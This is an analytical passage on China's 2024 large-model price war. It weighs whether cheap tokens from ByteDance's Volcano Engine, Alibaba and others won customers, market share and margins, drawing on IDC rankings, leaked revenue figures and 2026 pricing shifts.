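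A large price cut has little effect on a project's total cost if tokens are a small part of it. Tan said in May 2024 that 90% of innovative projects fail, and that lower model prices had reduced the cost of trial and error from 800,000 yuan to 8,000 (Wallstreetcn). That is a fall of 99%, almost the same as the fall from 120 yuan to 0.8, so he must have been counting almost only tokens. A company also has to pay staff to prepare data, connect the model to its software and check the results. If those tasks made up half of an 800,000-yuan trial, the trial would still cost about 403,000 yuan at the new price.

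Gartner was similarly cautious in *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* (2024), published that August. API prices had fallen by more than 90%, but Gartner expected very limited short-term effects on companies because they had few options for deploying the models, were at an early stage of adoption, and had inflexible cost structures. It expected them to move AI work gradually from their own machines to the cloud as prices continued to fall.

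In Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free*, a Baidu insider objected to the emphasis on price, saying that customers really care about how well a model works and that companies should pay attention to response speed as well as price. This view suited Baidu, whose best model had cost 120 yuan at the start of the month, but it is close to what Tan was saying by 2026.

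### Whether selling tokens is a good business

Even if a provider covers its costs, tokens may bring in too little money to matter. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) described the price cuts as a way to boost the companies' cloud businesses. It reported that AI models and other generative AI services brought in only 6.9% of Baidu's 4.7 billion yuan in cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024, or about 324 million yuan. KrASIA likewise called the models a "storefront" for other cloud services.

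Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, seemed to agree in February 2025, when he said that API revenue from Bailian, Alibaba's platform for selling models, was fairly small and that the Qwen models might not bring in much money directly. By March 2026, however, he expected model-as-a-service (MaaS) to become Alibaba Cloud's largest product by revenue. In May he said that the rapid growth of MaaS should improve the cloud division's gross margin (晚点).

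Alibaba's decisions changed along with its chief executive's views. That March it raised the prices of AI computing and storage by up to 34%, citing demand and higher supply-chain costs. It was also moving scarce computing capacity to token-based services, according to people familiar with the matter cited in TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI computing and storage prices by up to 34%* (2026). A company short of GPUs would probably do that only if it expected tokens to earn more, now or later, than renting the GPUs out. Management told investors in May that AI products had higher gross margins than traditional computing and storage (DIGITIMES).

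Wu's forecast had not yet come true. TMTPost's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*, a November 2026 analysis based on IDC's data, put Alibaba's MaaS revenue at about 2.7 billion yuan in the first half of the year. Alibaba's reported revenue from AI-related products in the same period, which includes a great deal of rented computing, was about eight times as large.

Volcano Engine's figures are stronger, though they come from a leak. In October 2026, 晚点 reported that its MaaS business had revenue of 4.8 billion yuan in the first half of the year at a gross margin above 55%, which implies a gross profit of more than 2.6 billion yuan. In *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*, Wang put MaaS revenue for all of 2025 at about 1.5 billion yuan. MaaS was ByteDance's largest AI business by revenue. The Doubao app, which had more users than any other AI app in China, took in less than 100 million yuan in the first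 half of 2026.

Nobody has audited these numbers, and leaked figures about Volcano Engine deserve some caution. Tan told the news outlet The Paper in June 2026 that the revenue figures circulating for Seedance were all too high, but he did not give correct ones. If 晚点's figures are roughly right, though, selling tokens had become a substantial business with a healthy gross margin. TMTPost argues that Volcano Engine could not have earned such a margin if it had bought its market share with subsidies, which is a reasonable inference about 2026.

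### Why the 2026 margin does not settle the 2024 dispute

This does not show that Doubao Pro covered its costs in 2024. The flagship's input price had risen from 0.8 yuan per million tokens in 2024 to 6 yuan by June 2026. If Doubao 2.1 Pro had a margin of exactly 55% on input, processing a million tokens would cost 2.70 yuan, more than three times the 2024 price. But Doubao Pro was a different and possibly much smaller model, so it could have cost far less to run.

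The product mix had also changed. Tan said in June that Seedance brought in more than half of MaaS revenue, and TMTPost estimated that about 89% of first-half revenue came from models other than language models, so the overall margin is a poor guide to the margin on text. If language models bring in 11% of revenue and everything else earns a 60% margin, language models must earn a margin of about 15% for the overall margin to reach 55%. If everything else earns 62%, language models roughly break even. 晚点 reported that every service has a positive margin, which rules out a loss on text in 2026 but not a very thin profit.

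Volcano Engine's gross margin also depends heavily on which costs it counts as direct. Lockwood, in notes on cloud providers' margins, points out that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, leaves the GPUs and data centres out of its direct costs. He puts its gross margin at 19% for the three months to June 2025, much lower than the company's own accounts imply. If a provider has sales of 100 yuan and counts 45 yuan of direct costs, its margin is 55%, but if it has left out 40 yuan of wear on its chips, the true margin is 15%. Volcano Engine can also share machines with ByteDance's other products, so ByteDance must choose how to divide the cost of those machines. The more it assigns to Douyin, for example, the cheaper an API token appears.

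Gross margin also normally excludes the cost of developing the model. This makes little difference to Volcano Engine for DeepSeek's models, but ByteDance has to pay for the researchers and computing behind Doubao and Seedance.

ByteDance was considering capital expenditure of up to $70 billion (about 480 billion yuan) for 2026, mainly on AI chips, data centres and related infrastructure, according to TMTPost's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？*, published in July. Gross profit of 2.6 billion yuan in six months, or 5.3 billion a year, would equal about 1% of that. The comparison is unfair to Volcano Engine because the spending also supports ByteDance's other products and the training of new models, and because chips and buildings last for years. But it does show that MaaS was far from paying for the group's investment in AI.

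Alibaba faced the same imbalance. Its capital spending rose by about 45% to 122 billion yuan in the 2026 financial year, though not all of that was for AI. It expected to invest more than the 380 billion yuan it had planned for AI, even as its adjusted quarterly profit fell sharply (Lim, in *Alibaba’s AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline*). Its finance chief, Toby Xu, blamed the investment for negative free cash flow but expected it to increase net cash flow eventually (DIGITIMES). The Wire China was less confident that volume would solve the problem, since rising costs had forced Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu to raise AI prices in 2026.

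To settle the dispute over 2024, ByteDance would have to publish how many Doubao Pro tokens outside customers bought in the months after its launch, what they paid after discounts, and what it cost to serve them. That cost would have to include wear on the chips, idle time and a fair share of the cost of any machines shared with other products. To show whether the model had paid for itself as a whole, ByteDance would also have to publish its development costs. A stock market listing would probably reveal some of this, as SiliconFlow's did, but Tan told The Paper there was no plan to list Volcano Engine separately. A Hong Kong prospectus normally covers three financial years, so one filed in 2028 would no longer have to include 2024.

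## Whether low prices won customers and market share

Use of Doubao grew 1,500-fold in the two years after the May 2024 price cuts, by Volcano Engine's count. The models processed 120 billion tokens a day at launch, 120 trillion in March 2026 and 180 trillion in June 2026. Tan had predicted that cheap tokens would bring heavy use. But the count includes ByteDance's own products as well as paying customers, so it is weak evidence that low prices won business.

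Reports also disagree about how fast use grew. Global Times' *ByteDance’s Doubao sparks attention over paid services plan* (2026) reports that use doubled in the three months to March, which implies about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025. Cheng says June's 180 trillion was 50% above the end of 2025, which implies 120 trillion. Cheng was probably comparing June with March, when use was 120 trillion. The 60 trillion figure also fits better with October 2025, when Volcano Engine reported just over 30 trillion.

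### What the daily total counts

IDC (International Data Corporation), the market research firm whose estimates Chinese cloud companies quote most often, gives far smaller figures. 晚点 reports that IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens for all use of large models on China's public clouds in 2025, or about 5.3 trillion a day. Volcano Engine's share was 49.5%, or 2.6 trillion a day. Doubao's own total was several times as large. 界面新闻 reported that it grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, which implies a little under 18 trillion tokens a day in June 2025.

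The gap was at least as wide in 2026. TMTPost reports that IDC counted 2,857.9 trillion tokens across China's whole MaaS market in the first half of the year, or 15.8 trillion a day. In March, the middle of that period, Doubao was processing 120 trillion a day. Even if Volcano Engine had used Doubao models to serve every token IDC counted, 87% of Doubao's total would have fallen outside IDC's count. If it had served half of them, the figure would be 93%.

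Most of the remainder probably comes from ByteDance's own products. The Doubao app had 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to QuestMobile data quoted by Huang, and ByteDance also uses the models in its programming tool, TRAE, and its agent-building platform, Coze. The 180 trillion total includes API customers, so Huang overstates the app's load by attributing all of it to the app. Some tokens may come from customers abroad, although a March 2026 headline on DoNews described the use as mainly Chinese. These figures are consistent with ByteDance's own products accounting for 80% or more of the total, but that share is inferred from two counts with different definitions.

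IDC's numbers also need to be read with care. In May 2026, it expected China's token consumption to grow 20-fold that year, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). The business outlet 产业家, in a July article on DoNews, put the forecast at about 40,000 trillion tokens. The first-half count was only 7% of that, so Chinese customers would have to use 13 times as many tokens in the second half as in the first to reach the forecast. Either the forecast was far too high or it covered more kinds of use than the count did.

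### Whether businesses used more because tokens were cheap

API price cuts don't affect users of the free Doubao app, so IDC's figures for the business market are a better test of Tan's prediction. Chinese customers spent 1.29 billion yuan on MaaS in the first half of 2025, 421% more than a year earlier, according to 环球网's *IDC:大模型市场爆发,百度智能云在AI大模型解决方案市场份额占16.6%*. Most of the first half of 2024 came before the price cuts, so the average price of a token almost certainly fell between the two periods. If so, use grew even more than spending. As Tan had predicted, businesses bought so many more tokens that their bills rose despite the lower prices, though improvements in the models during that year also explain some of the growth.

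The market was still small, which supports Gartner's August 2024 forecast that the price cuts would have little short-term effect on companies. China's MaaS spending over six months was about a twentieth of Alibaba Cloud's revenue in a single quarter in early 2024. Because low prices hold revenue down, this comparison understates how much businesses were using the models.

In the same six months, businesses spent 3.07 billion yuan, more than twice as much, on what IDC calls AI model solutions, in which a supplier adapts a model to a client's needs. The buyers were mainly state-owned companies and organizations in finance, government, energy, public services and healthcare. They wanted security, control and long-term maintenance. A bank that must keep its data on its own machines gains little from a cheaper API. Gartner advised companies to choose a suitable use before deciding whether to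 move the work to the cloud, and to consider the cost of the whole project.

Growth continued after prices stopped falling. IDC's token count for the first half of 2026 was 5.3 times that of a year earlier, while revenue grew almost tenfold, to 10.63 billion yuan. TMTPost calculates that average revenue per million tokens rose from about 2.0 yuan to 3.7. (The growth rate implies a market of 1.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, not the 1.29 billion IDC first published, so IDC probably revised the figure or changed its scope. On the original figure, the average rose from 2.4 yuan.)

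Video, which is expensive per token, accounts for much of this rise. Language models brought in 47% of revenue, or about 5 billion yuan, and probably processed nearly all the tokens, so they earned roughly 1.8 yuan per million tokens, only slightly less than the previous year's average for all models. A price drop of 10% or even 25% can hardly explain a fivefold increase in use. Tan's explanation for the past year's growth, that models had become good enough for production work, is more convincing.

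### What IDC's market shares measure

Volcano Engine has led most of IDC's rankings since 2024, but the rankings do not all measure the same thing.

| Period | What IDC measured | Volcano Engine | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Model use on public clouds, in tokens | 46.4% | — |
| 2025 | Model use on public clouds, in tokens | 49.5% | 28% |
| First half of 2026 | Revenue from all enterprise MaaS | 45.1% | 25.2% |
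| First half of 2026 | MaaS revenue from language models only | 10.2% | 46.6% |

Volcano Engine's 2024 market share is the best evidence that its low price won customers. Doubao went on general sale only in mid-May, yet Volcano Engine finished the year with almost half of all use. A newcomer charging 120 yuan per million tokens could hardly have gained that share.

The low price made Volcano Engine competitive, but it cannot fully explain the company's lead, because the price advantage lasted less than a week. From 21 May customers could use Qwen-Long at 0.5 yuan or one of Baidu's light models for free, and DeepSeek's price was close to Doubao's throughout. Volcano Engine still processed more tokens than any of these competitors. Doubao Pro may have been better value than the free models, which were less capable, and Volcano Engine may have had more computing power to offer than a small laboratory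 like DeepSeek.

In October 2026 IDC changed its headline measure from tokens to revenue. 晚点 explains that tokens had become a poor guide to a provider's position, because prices differ widely between models for text, pictures, speech and video, and a provider can increase usage by cutting prices without earning more. On 29 October Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud each announced that IDC had ranked it first, Volcano Engine by share of all MaaS revenue and Alibaba Cloud by share of revenue from language models.

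The language-model ranking is more relevant here because the 2024 price war was over language models. Alibaba came first with 46.6%, Zhipu second with 10.6% and Volcano Engine third, according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一*. Applying these shares to TMTPost's figures for the market gives about 2.3 billion yuan for Alibaba and about 0.5 billion for Volcano Engine. Volcano Engine had set off the large companies' price cuts, but it was earning less than a quarter as much from language models as Alibaba, which had cut its prices in response.

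This is hard to reconcile with Volcano Engine's share of almost half of all tokens the year before. If it had still served half of the tokens IDC counted in the first half of 2026, its text revenue would have been about 0.36 yuan per million tokens. That is less than half of Doubao Pro's input price in 2024, and below even the 0.6 yuan it charged for input to Doubao 2.0 Lite. Discounts and cached input could bring the average that low, but a fall in its share of text use is at least as likely. Alibaba's management said that demand for its API tokens in May and June was more than ten times that of the previous November and December, while Doubao's daily total roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and June.

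A model's ability probably matters more than its price here too. Coding was the fastest way to earn money from language models in early 2026, and Tan told 36Kr that ByteDance had "truly earned a seat at the table" in coding only with Doubao 2.1, which came out a week before the half-year ended.

### Seedance's part in the growth

Volcano Engine's lead in revenue came mainly from Seedance, which according to Tan made up more than half of MaaS sales. TMTPost estimates that Volcano Engine had about three quarters of China's non-language MaaS market, which includes video, images and speech, while Alibaba had about 6%.

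Customers wanted Seedance even though it was expensive. TMTPost calculates that video accounted for between 2.6% and 4.3% of the market's tokens but almost a third of its revenue, with video tokens priced at more than ten times the average of other tokens. After the Lunar New Year, the games company CMGE said that users often waited more than three hours for a video, even with a 499-yuan monthly subscription to Jimeng, ByteDance's video and image app. Volcano Engine did not open the API for Seedance 2.0 until April, at least two months after the model became popular, because it was working on copyright protection. That month it raised its MaaS revenue target for the year from 10 billion yuan to 15 billion.

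Cheap text models could still have helped indirectly, by bringing in customers who later bought video. Tan said the number of business customers that had each used more than a trillion tokens in total had risen from 100 to 200 in six months. But a cumulative count can only rise, and it does not show what those customers bought first. He also said that almost half of Seedance's business was overseas, where a price war in China was less likely to have attracted customers. The simpler explanation is that film-makers and advertisers came for Seedance itself.

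The lead therefore depends on one product staying ahead. Kling, the video model of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, had revenue of more than 1.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and its second-quarter revenue more than tripled from a year earlier. Tan expects language models to become the larger market and told 36Kr he hoped they would make up more of his sales.

### The rest of the cloud market

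Volcano Engine is much smaller than Alibaba Cloud in cloud computing as a whole. Press reports put its total revenue for 2024 at more than 12 billion yuan, about half of Alibaba Cloud's revenue for a single quarter that year. Model sales cannot have made up most of that total, since leaked figures put MaaS revenue at only about 1.5 billion yuan even in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Alibaba Cloud's revenue reached 41.6 billion yuan, nearly nine times what Volcano Engine earned from MaaS in the whole first half of that year.

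If cheap models draw customers to other cloud services, Volcano Engine should have gained market share in those services after May 2024, and among carmakers it did. The business outlet 象先志 (2026), in *阿里云与火山重分汽车云*, used IDC's figures to track the market for computing, storage and networks rented to the car industry. Volcano Engine was outside the top five in the first half of 2024, entered it in the second half, and was second by the first half of 2026. Alibaba led with 45.1%, and the two together had more than 60% of a market worth 8.34 billion yuan. Volcano Engine therefore had at least 15%, or about 1.2 billion yuan, which is more than twice its estimated revenue from language models.

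The timing fits the storefront theory, but carmakers were mainly renting machines to train driver-assistance systems, and the price of Doubao tokens is irrelevant to that work. Volcano Engine's experience renting GPUs to model developers since 2022 is a likelier reason for its rise. Even with cheap models, it still had to compete for ordinary cloud contracts. It bid when the carmaker Voyah sought a supplier for its vehicle data in March 2026, but Voyah's three leading candidates were Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

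Doubao has a more direct role in car software. Volcano Engine ranked first in AI cockpit systems, with 45% of the market, and said that more than 7 million vehicles used Doubao, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). Carmakers can pay by usage, so low token prices should help win them. But the whole market was worth only 710 million yuan in the first half of 2026, so Volcano Engine's share was about 320 million yuan.

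### Cheap and expensive models in 2026

In 2026, Chinese providers raised some prices and cut others. If models were still as interchangeable as Zhang Junlin thought in May 2024, a provider that raised its prices would lose its customers to one that cut them.

Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% on 12 February, citing strong demand, and raised the price of access to its most advanced model in March and again in April. Tencent Cloud and Alibaba also raised their AI prices that year. DeepSeek, by contrast, offered a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro and then, in late April, cut the price of cached input across its whole range to a tenth of the launch price. The phone maker Xiaomi, which also develops models, cut prices too.

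Zhipu kept its customers. 晚点 reports that the company earned revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, including 825 million from its platform and API. The start-up Moonshot also found buyers for its Kimi models, which are larger and more expensive than most. But DeepSeek attracted customers with low prices, including some who used its models through Volcano Engine. Someone at a leading cloud company told 晚点 that price influences customers once models are close in ability.

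Both strategies most likely worked because customers were buying models for different jobs. Many models can sort emails by subject about equally well, so a company can choose the cheapest. Repairing a large program is harder. If a cheap model fails, an engineer may spend an hour correcting its work, and that hour costs far more than the company saved on tokens.

The price increases are weaker evidence of this than they look, because providers had other reasons to raise prices. Zhipu was short of computing power, and a provider that can't serve all its customers has less reason to worry about losing some. Rising costs also pushed up prices at Tencent and Alibaba. Zhipu's revenue shows that enough customers stayed, but it doesn't show how many moved their simpler work to DeepSeek.

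ByteDance now sells other companies' models alongside its own in its office agent, Doubao Work. On 12 November 2026 it added Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to National Business Daily's *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026). Subscribers pay with credits, and the menu shows how quickly each model uses them up. ByteDance also introduced discounts at set times of day and temporarily lowered the rates for Doubao 2.1 Lite and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

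DoNews's *豆包工作下调多款模型消耗倍率* (2026) reported that the rate for those two light models was down to 0.01 by 24 November. In a test of 50 kinds of office task, from investment research to making slides, the average cost was 0.065 yuan with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 3.134 yuan with GLM 5.3 and 3.990 yuan with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about 48 and 61 times as much as DeepSeek. Much of that gap is due to a promotion, since Doubao Work also waives the charge for small tasks, and more than 88% of the DeepSeek tests cost nothing. Still, ByteDance would have little reason to offer the two expensive models if office workers regarded all three as interchangeable.

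Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users three months after its launch, and ByteDance put its annual recurring revenue from business customers at more than 2 billion yuan. Like Baidu in May 2024, it offers light models nearly free and charges for the capable ones.
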